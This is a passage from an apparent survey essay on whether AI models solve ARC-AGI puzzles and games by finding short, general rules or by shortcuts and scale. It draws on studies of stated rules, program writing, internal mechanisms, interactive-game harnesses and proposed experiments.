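This rule fails on a grid that contains a thin L-shape, five cells wide and five tall, and a solid rectangle of three cells by four. The rectangle is larger, with 12 cells to the L-shape's nine, but the L-shape's bounding box covers 25. The mistake can affect the score only if a test input includes two such objects.

### Asking models for their rules

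In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues looked for shortcuts by asking models to state a rule along with each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of fairly easy puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and the set has 480 test grids. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 attempted each grid once as text, with digits for colours, and once as an image.

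The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it matched the designer's idea, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. When four researchers independently sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85% of the rules on average.

One puzzle requires removing the top and bottom objects, and one person stated exactly that rule. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stands for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations, but the grid Gemini produced was wrong. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Among the colour numbers that appeared least often, Claude chose the second smallest, which happened to be right. The numbers are only labels, so a rule that depends on their order is unrelated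 to what the puzzle tests.

The table gives results for models that could also run Python code. The text figures for intended rules combine the study's separate breakdowns for correct and incorrect grids.

| Solver | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
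| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| People | | | 73% | at least 54% |

When the tasks were given as text, o3 and Gemini found the intended rule less often than their accuracy suggested, because a rule about digits can also produce the right grid. About 27% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. Claude, however, stated the intended rule slightly more often than it produced the right grid.

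When tasks were presented as images, accuracy understated how often all three models recognized the rule, because they often recognized it but then got the grid's dimensions wrong or put an object slightly out of place. Such visual errors affected about half of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, had already found that the version of GPT-4 that takes images did substantially worse on ConceptARC than the text version. Much of the trouble may lie in reading the picture, though from scores alone it could look like a lack of concepts.

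The comparison with people is less secure than the comparison between formats. People saw only images, so they had no digits to build shortcuts from, and nobody has tested whether they would use such shortcuts if given digits. The study also has no rules for people's incorrect grids, and about 19% of the rules for their correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. The 54% figure is therefore a minimum, and it would be about 67% if the unclassified rules resembled the others.

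Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on ARC itself. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", which leaves every puzzle's rule unchanged. GPT-5.2's score on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles fell by about 14 points in each of two runs, from 77.2% to 63.2% and from 80.8% to 67.1%. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The model evidently relied on the usual digits in some way. It may have used their numerical order, or it may have had more practice at reading grids written in digits, in which case the drop would reflect a weakness in perception more than in abstraction.

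### Ten test inputs instead of one

Beger and colleagues sorted rules from 2025 models, and no one has directly repeated their study on the strongest models of late 2026. Two later studies tested newer models for the same weakness in other ways.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles for the 16 concepts, each with three demonstration pairs and ten test inputs. A shortcut that gives the right answer on one test input is much less likely to do so on all ten. The best open model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test inputs right. It solved at least one input on 93% of the puzzles but all ten on only 23%.

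If Qwen had either fully understood each puzzle or missed it completely, it would have solved all ten inputs on about 63% of the puzzles. Some of the shortfall must come from slips. A solver who always knows the rule but gets one grid in ten wrong would complete only 35% of the puzzles. But that solver would get 90% of the individual grids right, far more than Qwen did, so Qwen probably also used partial rules on many puzzles. It scored 83% on "centre" but only 36% on "same and different", which requires comparing objects.

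Models may learn partial rules partly because they see too few demonstrations. Mondorf and colleagues trained an 18-million-parameter image model, much smaller than the language models, on the demonstrations alone. It solved all ten inputs on 2% of the puzzles when trained on three pairs per puzzle, and on 58% when trained on 24. None of the language models had reached 58% with three pairs. The extra pairs would rule out many shortcuts, but they also gave the network more training in general.

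### Other uses of the same rule

Someone who knows that the largest object turns red can do more than fill in a test grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five further uses of a rule on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair without changing too much
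- work out a possible input from an output

In the invented puzzle, the last of these would mean checking that a grid's red object is the largest and then changing its colour.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the right test grid on 84% to 89% of the puzzles, Kimi K2.5 on 63%, and MiniMax M2.5 on 73%. The models passed all five other tests on 21% to 58% of the puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

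Part of this drop comes from requiring a pass on all five tests. A solver who passes each test 85% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 44% of the time. The study also has no human scores for the five tests, and most of the models ran at low reasoning settings, so we can't use the results to judge how far the models fall short of people. The results do show differences between models that don't appear in the usual score. Kimi had the lowest score on test grids, but it passed all five tests nearly twice as often as MiniMax.

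In the study, when a model's program was correct but one of its other answers was wrong, that answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This low rate is less informative than it looks because it is nearly guaranteed: an answer that breaks the intended rule will also disagree with a program that implements it. The figure does rule out the possibility that the model was consistently applying a slightly different rule of its own.

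In a follow-up, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test and repeated the tests with new examples. The model failed at least once on 15 of the 20 puzzles, while its programs never failed, even on up to 10,000 additional grids. For these puzzles, GPT-5.4 had found a general rule and written it down correctly, but it did not apply the rule reliably without running the program.

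### The price of a checkable rule

A program is the easiest kind of rule to check, since anyone can run it on new grids. In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a model loses when it must write one. They tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles in two ways. In one, the model gave only grids, and a vote over 12 samples selected two answers for each test input. In the other, it wrote programs using a library of 91 grid functions, and its answers were the programs' outputs.

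Gemini solved 93 puzzles with grids alone and 68 with the best program-writing method. Only seven puzzles were solved with a program but never directly. Letting the model write ordinary Python helped somewhat, but 21 of the puzzles it had solved directly remained unsolved by every program-writing method the researchers tried.

Gemini's programs reproduced every demonstration on 106 of the 120 puzzles, but on at least 38 of those the submitted program got the test wrong. So fitting all the demonstrations on ARC-AGI-2 is weak evidence that a solver has the intended rule. Failing to fit them is much stronger evidence that it doesn't, because a program almost never got the test right without reproducing the demonstrations.

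Because programs can be checked against the demonstrations, the system could also stop as soon as it had two that fitted them and gave different answers. This saved 38% of the permitted model calls at the largest budget without lowering the score. A search that edited and recombined two existing programs, with no more calls to the model, solved about nine more puzzles than the two programs did unedited. The same kind of search without a language model found no program that fitted all the demonstrations of any puzzle, so the useful ideas came from the model.

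Gemini solved 28 puzzles directly but not with the function library. On 27 of them, it had written at least one program that fitted all the demonstrations but failed the test, so it could give the right grid even when it wrote down the wrong rule. One possible reason is that some rules are easier to apply than to code, as Li and colleagues had found with perceptual judgements. Another is that Gemini had seen the answers to these public puzzles in training, which Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues could not rule out.

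A better model did not close the gap between direct answers and programs. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 110 out of 120 with eight direct answers per test input and 73 with eight Python programs per puzzle. Programs may not always do worse, since Frieder's high-scoring system also writes them, though it revises the resulting grids before submitting them.

If Gemini wasn't recalling answers, it probably relied on something closer to the intended rule when it solved tasks directly than when it wrote programs, since the wrong rules in its programs produced wrong grids. However, a grid doesn't show which rule Gemini used to produce it.

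### Looking for rules inside networks

Researchers can sometimes find out what a network computes without relying on its own explanations. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how the open model Llama3-70B handles simple rules. Each prompt contained two complete three-word sequences and a third for the model to finish. All three followed the same pattern, either ABA ("lamp river lamp") or ABB ("lamp river river"). The words were random, so the model could not rely on which words usually occur together. It completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

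Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the words in each example and mark them by role, as A or B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in the later layers look up the word that has that role in the unfinished sequence.

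To test this account, they wrote pairs of prompts in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying a head's activity from one prompt into the other pushed the model towards the answer the other rule would give. Switching off the most important heads quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Switching off unimportant heads in the same layers did so only when nearly all of them were off. Rodrigues and Kang's similar test of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had found no such difference.

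This is close to what Krakauer and colleagues asked for, since two variables inside the network can stand for any words. The variables are not perfectly abstract, because the heads also keep some information about the particular words. A rule with two roles is also much simpler than most ARC rules. Basic language models of Llama 3's generation did poorly on ARC, so this mechanism is not enough to solve the puzzles.

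Li and Webb (2026) studied when such a mechanism develops in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* They trained small networks from scratch on the same kind of sequences, then altered the internal signal for A or B. If a network's answer switched to the one the other rule would give, it was using the abstract role. This almost never happened in networks trained on 200 different examples but always did in those trained on 100,000 or more.

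Another experiment by Li and Webb shows that a score can reveal little about how a network reaches its answers. They trained some networks on fully biased data, in which half the words appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a network could succeed by memorizing each word's role. These networks and those trained on unbiased data all scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions. But altering the internal signal switched the answer 98% of the time in the networks trained on unbiased data and almost never in those trained on fully biased data. When the researchers reversed the words' roles, the networks with fully biased training and a small vocabulary failed.

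A large and varied set of examples produced the abstract mechanism in these networks. Needing a lot of data is therefore poor evidence against abstraction, which weakens the second premise of Vahdati and colleagues. However, Li and Webb reproduced only the first of Yang and colleagues' three stages and did not study current large models. Outsiders can't run these experiments on closed frontier models because they can't access the models' internal activity.

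Mondorf and colleagues came closest to such a study on ARC-style puzzles. They recorded the internal state of Qwen3.5-27B after it had read each puzzle's demonstrations, then compared these states across puzzles. In the middle layers, the states for two puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, were closer than the states for two that required different operations in 73% of comparisons (chance would give 50%). Among puzzles that looked alike, the figure was still 72%. The model seems to represent "recolour" as something that many puzzles share. Nobody has yet altered these states to see whether the answers change, so we don't know whether Qwen uses this representation to produce its answers.

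### Orbits without gravity

The clearest case of correct answers without the intended law comes from astronomy. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had never seen. All the orbits followed from Newton's law of gravity:

force = constant × mass of sun × mass of planet ÷ distance².

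The researchers then trained the network further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet. This should be easy for a network that has learned Newton's law. But its predictions were poor, and the equation that best fit them looked nothing like Newton's and changed depending on which solar systems the researchers tested. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned rules of thumb that were good enough to predict orbits but did not transfer to a closely related question.

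Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network failed because of the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network started with no information about which positions were close together. It never learned an accurate map of the positions, so it could not work out distances. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to make the network more stable. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces.

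Transformers can learn the law, but these networks did so only after people chose the right restriction. Liu and colleagues limited the network to the immediate past, which is all it needs to predict a planet's next position, much as Liao and Gu built symmetries into CompressARC. When the network could see a long history, it could predict the next position by continuing the ellipse, without computing forces. Both studies tested transformers trained specifically on orbits, so they show that a model can predict accurately without learning the law, but not whether current language models do this.

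*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Kumar and colleagues, proposes that this kind of disorder is common, and that ordinary training tends to split up information that belongs together and entangle functions that should be independent. They compared small networks that all produced the same picture. Networks evolved through an open-ended search were neatly organized inside, while those trained in the usual way were disorganized. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) adds that such faults are largely undetectable from outputs on familiar data alone. These picture-producing networks are a very simple case, though, and Yang and colleagues' findings suggest that ordinary training can also produce orderly parts.

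### Whether the stated rule is the rule used

Most of the evidence about shortcuts in ARC puzzles comes from rules that models stated, but a model could find the grid in one way and then make up a plausible rule. Beger and colleagues (2025) checked for this by comparing each stated rule with the grid the model produced. When the puzzles were presented as text, the two matched in 98% of o3's answers, 94% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's.

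That makes the stated rules useful evidence, but they don't prove which rule a model used, because different rules can produce the same grid. A model whose stated rule is "largest object" but which actually compares boxes would pass this check on the invented puzzle. A model may also have no single rule for a puzzle. When the researchers ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although the overall percentages hardly changed.

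The objection is weaker for programs. When a computer runs a program to produce the grid, as in Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues' experiment, the stated rule is the rule used. However, this tells us about the model's programs and not about how it answers directly.

Psychologists have long known that people, too, can give confident but mistaken reasons for their own choices. Someone who sees at a glance which object should turn red may say "the largest" only because the researcher asked for a rule, and may never have counted cells. The 7% figure for people's shortcuts and the 27% figure for o3's therefore depend equally on self-reports. A grid with the thin L-shape and the solid rectangle would test either people or o3 without relying on their explanations.

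## The rules that agents write down in interactive games

An agent can solve a grid puzzle with a wrong rule, but in an ARC-AGI-3 game it acts on a rule dozens of times, and a wrong one soon makes it waste moves or lose the level. The games also last long enough that agents need to take notes, which outsiders can read.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the 25 public games, tu93 and g50t. In tu93, the player crosses a maze and disarms turrets on the way to a goal. In g50t, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's previous path, and the player has to plan each run so that ghosts hold switches open. Nobody tells the player these rules. A newcomer might rewind by accident, see a second figure start to move and take it for an enemy. The ghost's rule fits in a sentence, but a player can't work it out from a single picture of the board, because the ghost's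 next step depends on what the player did earlier.

Players don't get far by luck. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers tested each game with a million random moves and required that these moves beat no level after the first.

### How the score works

For each level, the Foundation divides the human baseline by the agent's number of moves and squares the result:

level score = (baseline moves ÷ agent's moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

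An agent that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The Foundation stops an agent that has used five times the baseline, so the slowest possible finish earns 4%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.

In a six-level game the weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes the game with twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%. One that matches the baseline for the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6 ÷ 21, or 29%. A total of 62.7% could therefore come from an agent that finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or from one that played most games perfectly and failed the rest.

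The baseline is stricter than it sounds because it counts only the people who finish a level. Ten people try each game, and if four or five finish a level, the third-fastest sets its baseline. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

The score penalizes moves but not thinking, so an agent can try a thousand plans in its own simulator without losing a point. But the simulator is useful only if it predicts what the game will do, so the agent has to learn the rules first. A low number of moves is therefore fairly good evidence that an agent has an accurate rule, though not that the rule is short. Scoring only moves also somewhat exaggerates agents' advantage over people, who may lose points by pressing a key just to see what happens because that is quicker than thinking.

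### From under 1% to 100%

At the March launch, four frontier models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. In six-level games, an agent would score about 0.5% if it finished only the first level of each game and took three times the baseline number of moves. Scores then rose quickly, as this table of results on the semi-private games shows. ARC Prize supplied the July figures, and Faisal supplied the standard-harness figures from October onwards.

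| Model | Released | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's score of 97.7% without naming the harness, but the score is presumably an adapter result. Tufa Labs won the Kaggle contest for these games with 72.56%, and no one has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

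High scores on the grid puzzles did not predict success in the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. As late as November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.55% on the same tests. If these models inferred the grids' rules through a general ability, that ability helped them little when they had to gather the evidence themselves. Poor memory may explain some of the gap, since an agent in a game has to keep track of hundreds of moves, while a grid puzzle shows all its evidence at once.

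### GPT-6 Astra's notes

The best evidence for the abstraction account on any version of ARC is ARC Prize's September report on GPT-6 Astra. According to the report, Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". It wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the board and planning moves. To give an invented example, a line of such shorthand for the game with the ghosts might read "rewind → ghost repeats last path; switch open while ghost on it". The line is short and applies to any layout of walls and switches.

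Writing accurate rules was more useful to Astra than to the models that Beger and colleagues asked to explain their answers. Under the standard harness, Astra passes on what it has worked out mainly through its notes, so leaving out a rule or getting it wrong will make it use more moves later.

Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In that adapter run, the model used maximum reasoning effort and kept its hidden reasoning as well as its notes, so the result can't be credited to the notes alone. It still shows a kind of transfer, because later levels build on earlier ones, and an agent that had only stored the winning moves of level 1 couldn't use them in level 2.

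The costs point the same way. These are the totals that ARC Prize reports for Astra at four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

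Higher scores cost Astra less money under the standard harness, whereas they cost o3 more on the first version of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize explains that with more reasoning the model finishes games in fewer moves, so it needs fewer calls and fewer tokens overall. A grid puzzle offers hardly any chance to reuse a rule, but a game has many levels, so an agent that finds the rule early recovers the money spent on finding it.

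Part of the saving may simply come from avoiding the cost of failure. An agent that doesn't understand a level keeps playing until it reaches the limit of five times the baseline, and each move costs money, so some of the $48,090 probably paid for aimless play.

Astra is still expensive. If each run covers the 55 semi-private games once, Astra costs about $315 per game with the adapter at maximum effort and $475 under the standard harness. ARC Prize's figures for human testers imply about ten minutes per game, which would cost around $3 at the wage Vahdati and colleagues assumed. Their fifth premise, that people solve these problems for far less money, is therefore better supported for the games than for the grids.

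ARC Prize designed the games to test whether a system can efficiently build causal models of new environments, and it considers that Astra has shown this ability. It adds that the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and that it isn't calling Astra artificial general intelligence. Still, the result makes it hard to maintain the survey's stronger claim, that no current system discovers abstractions spontaneously. Nobody gave Astra the rules of the hidden games or a notation for them, although its training may have included a good deal of practice at similar tasks.

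### What a harness remembers

Astra's two headline scores come from the same weights, and the gap between them depends on what information is kept from one move to the next. The standard harness keeps only the model's notes. The provider adapter also keeps its hidden reasoning and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, replaces the older parts of long conversations with a summary.

The dispute began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI. Its researchers reviewed the model's attempts and found two problems with the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time from a record of past moves with brief notes. Second, it dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only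 about 42 boards fit.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

In March the Foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because it wanted to measure the model and not the skill of whoever built the harness around it. It had seen a specially built harness raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game the model scored 0.0% with or without that harness, so the harness probably contained some of the answer to the first game.

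Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings that contain no advice about games. In his reply, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but considered general settings fair if every customer can use them. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both results.

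The standard score is safer for comparing models over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with an adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% under the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%. In November's results, Fable 5.2 leads under the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with an adapter.

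The adapter score seems the better guide to whether a model can find the rules of a game. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had only her notes to go by would play badly too, and we wouldn't conclude that she couldn't work out the rules. TNW reports that the adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast on the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved under both harnesses.

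The adapter result is of limited use for judging compactness because nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the reasoning state that the adapter preserves. The readable notes come from the set-up with the lower score. Astra may have scored lower there because its shorthand left out information it needed, or because it knew the rule but lost track of where everything was.

Another run makes hidden reasoning look less important. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, according to TNW. Astra had little hidden reasoning to retain in that run, so its advantage over the standard harness probably came from keeping a better record of the game. The result also suggests that Astra doesn't need a long search before each move, and that it either recognizes the mechanics quickly or works them out in the replies it writes as it plays.

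### Whether the rules have to be short, runnable or checked

An agent can write its rules as sentences or as a program that predicts the next board. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four versions of one agent, each adding a requirement to the one before:

1. The *textual* agent describes the game in words.
2. The *executable* agent must also maintain a program that simulates the game.
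3. The *simplification* agent receives regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with shared rules.
4. The *verification* agent must also make its program reproduce every board it has seen so far, exactly, and gets tools for checking this.

In the game with the ghosts, an agent might first record that a second figure appears in one place and walks right, and later that another appears somewhere else and walks down. A simplification prompt would push the agent to merge the two notes into one rule, "ghosts repeat my last path". Verification would replay the recorded moves through the program and report any board where the program put a ghost in the wrong place. All four agents could write and run Python at any time, so the experiment compares the effects of different requirements, not of access to code.

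Rodionov ran each version once on the 25 public games with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at two levels of reasoning effort. The verification agent came first in all four settings, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. The simplification agent beat the merely executable one in every setting except the weakest. With GPT-5.5, the textual agent beat the executable one at both levels of effort, so requiring a program didn't always help. A stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than any of the requirements.

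Having the agent simplify its program is the closest these games come to testing whether compactness helps. Rodionov calls this a practical stand-in for minimum description length, since the agent doesn't count bits. Simplification seems to help a little, but each setting was run only once, so the small difference could be chance. Fox and colleagues found that results for most models vary considerably from run to run. Verification has the same limitation as the feedback in a refinement loop, since a program that reproduces every board so far may still fail on the next level.

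The requirements mattered even less with the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. At maximum effort, the textual agent completed every public level with 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The verification agent also completed every level, both at maximum effort, where it scored slightly higher at about 99%, and at lower effort. The same model scored 13.3% on these games in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Rodionov's agents had persistent files, a shell and a controller that prompted them to continue, but no instructions about particular games.

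Much of the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% between July and September may therefore not reflect a better ability to find rules. GPT-5.6 Sol could apparently already find them, at least in the easier public games, if it had somewhere to keep its work. Rodionov claims success only on the public set, because GPT-5.6 Sol came out after those games and may have been trained on them.

### Searching a full record of play

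Like any summary, notes require the writer to decide what to keep before knowing what will matter. An agent that mistakes the ghost for an enemy is unlikely to record the path it walked before rewinding, but it needs that path to work out the rule. Fox and colleagues, who won first place in the 2026 paper track, removed this decision with a harness called PRO-LONG. It appends every move and every resulting board to a log, which the agent searches with code. The instructions are about 30 lines long, compared with about 600 for an earlier agent by Rodionov.

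Adding the log raised the coding agent's scores on the public games by an average of 18.0 points. With Claude Opus 4.6, the system scored 42.4%, the best public result for that model. With GPT-5.5, it scored 41.2%, slightly below the best specialized harness (45.1%), but used 5.8 times fewer tokens. Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4% when Fox and colleagues removed their usual limit of 500 moves and took the better of two attempts.

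Extra tools for writing notes added little once the agent had the log, and the log helped most in games where the current board doesn't determine what happens next. The log was the best memory in the experiment even though it compresses nothing. This needn't count against compactness, because the log only stores evidence and the agent still has to find a rule in it. In level 7 of a game called s5i5, Fable 5 used its long log to arrive at a shorter rule. It wrote a simulator of the game, replayed its logged moves through it, compared the predicted boards with the recorded ones and revised a rule that didn't fit.

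Frieder's Kaggle agent works similarly but uses much less computing power. It keeps confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, and it scored 75.56 on the running leaderboard. Agents can therefore write readable rules without the largest closed models.

### From one game to another

None of these experiments tests whether a rule found in one game helps in the next. Rodionov gave the agent an empty workspace for each game, as did Fox and colleagues. The designers also screened the games for novelty, which leaves few rules to reuse from one game to another. General habits, such as trying each key once before making a plan, could still carry over. For grid puzzles, Continual-ARC found that stored programs saved almost nothing on new rules, and there is no comparable measurement for the games.

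Fox and colleagues came closest with NetHack, an old computer game in which the player explores a dungeon and death is permanent. When an agent kept its log across five consecutive games, it scored up to 2.2 times as high as it did without a log. However, the five games used a fixed random seed, which normally produces the same dungeon, so the agent could have gained by remembering where the stairs were.

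Even transfer between levels of one game was unreliable until recently. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which some agents noticed what a move did locally but never worked out a correct rule for the whole game from it. Others borrowed the wrong idea from a game they knew, or completed an early level without learning anything that worked on later ones. Astra's results suggest that these failures have become much rarer.

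It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from practice on similar games. A company can have a model invent puzzles, check its own solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, over and over. The Foundation believes this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not anyone intended it. For the interactive version, the Foundation made the hidden games harder than the public ones and different in kind, but it can't stop a company from inventing its own games. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI credits advances in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which could include any amount of such practice.

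In Chollet's terms, practice on invented games would increase a model's prior knowledge and leave it less to discover. A model that had played a hundred games with delayed copies of the player would need only a few bits of information to identify the ghost in g50t. It would still have to notice that this game has a ghost and discover what the switches do. People have a similar advantage, since most have played video games before being tested.

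Claude Opus 4.6 gives a rough idea of what a model can do without practice on the public games. The Foundation tested it at the March launch, so it had seen at most the few games released earlier as a preview. It scored 0.5% on the hidden games in the official harness, but 42.4% on the public ones when given a full log, a coding environment and those 30 lines of instructions. The second score is not far below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Access to the published games can't explain it, although earlier training on other games might. Astra scored much higher, close to 100% on harder games, but that was six months later, when companies had had time to build thousands of imitations.

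## Tests that would tell the two accounts apart, and what they mean for forecasts

Outsiders can't tell how much of GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score came from practice on imitation games. Comparing published scores rarely settles such questions, because the systems differ in many ways at once. An experiment that changes one thing at a time is more likely to answer them.

The two accounts could also both be true, since scale may be what enables systems to find short rules. The tests below therefore compare a strict version of the scaling account, in which a system succeeds through wide practice on similar puzzles and heavy search, with the claim that it finds short rules and reuses them.

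| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Scaling account predicts | Abstraction account predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. New surface | Rule, number of demonstrations | Symbols, shapes or medium | Score falls as the surface gets less familiar | Score barely changes |
| 1b. New rule | Input grids | Rule | Wrong answers follow a more familiar rule | Answers follow the new rule |
| 2. Less practice material | Network, total computation | Augmented and synthetic puzzles | Large fall | Small fall |
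| 3. Later puzzles | Model, harness, difficulty for people | Date and designers of the puzzles | Score falls on new designers' puzzles | Score stays the same |
| 4. Rule inspection | Puzzle, programming language | Test inputs | Long rules that fail on new inputs | Rules about as short as the intended one, which keep working |
| 5. Savings | Model, unseen test puzzles | Whether the model keeps what it learned | Savings only on familiar rules | Savings on new rules too |
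| 6. New concepts | Budget, method of checking | Whether known concepts are enough | Success only where they are | Possibly some success elsewhere |

### A new surface or a new rule

A tester could pose the red-object puzzle in words instead of a grid. The first demonstration would describe crates that hold 12, 4 and 3 apples, with a red label on the crate of 12. The tester would convert the other two demonstrations in the same way, and the test crates would hold 9, 6 and 4 apples. A solver that finds "mark the largest" in the grids should also find it in the crates.

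Such a conversion can easily change the difficulty. If the crates have no widths, the wrong rule about the widest object can no longer be applied, and the crate version becomes easier than the grid version. The tester would have to give every crate a width and make the one with six apples the widest in the test.

A system may also have trouble reading the new format. The models that Beger and colleagues tested on images often stated the right rule and then misplaced cells. A tester can ask each system to copy every input before solving the puzzle, then compare formats only on puzzles whose inputs it copied correctly. The same check would help explain why GPT-5.2 lost about 14 points when other symbols replaced the digits.

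Case and Danger built a version of their program AlexNot, called AlexNot-ODE, that rediscovers differential equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. Searching for short descriptions evidently works outside grids, but this test doesn't allow anyone to adapt the system between formats, as Case and Danger did.

The reverse test keeps the three input grids and changes the outputs, so that every object except the largest turns red. If a system relies on having often met "paint the largest object", some of its wrong answers should still follow that rule. Testers therefore need to record the wrong answers, not just count them. Vahdati and colleagues also treat errors as evidence. They expect a system with compact abstractions to fail gradually, in ways that reveal which building block it lacks, and a system that depends on scale to fail abruptly. Human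 solvers should also try both versions, because the reversed rule may be harder.

### Less practice material

For the second test, someone could train three copies of one network, using the same total computation for each. One copy would get only the 1,147 public puzzles, another would also get altered versions of them, and a third would get synthetic puzzles as well. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, every concept needed for ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles already appears in its training puzzles. If so, the first copy would see every concept it needs for that evaluation.

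If the copies get equal computation, with a budget of 3.26 million training examples (about as many as NVARC used), the first copy would see each real puzzle about 2,800 times. Networks tend to memorize material they see that often, so a low score might be due more to repetition than to a lack of practice. To reduce this risk, the tester could stop the first copy's training at its best point and use the remaining computation for test-time training.

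A large fall would still be ambiguous. Li and Webb's small networks developed an abstract mechanism only when they had many varied examples, so synthetic puzzles may cause abstraction instead of replacing it. Testing all three copies on the new-surface puzzles would help resolve this. If the copy with synthetic practice also does best on them, the practice probably taught it something general.

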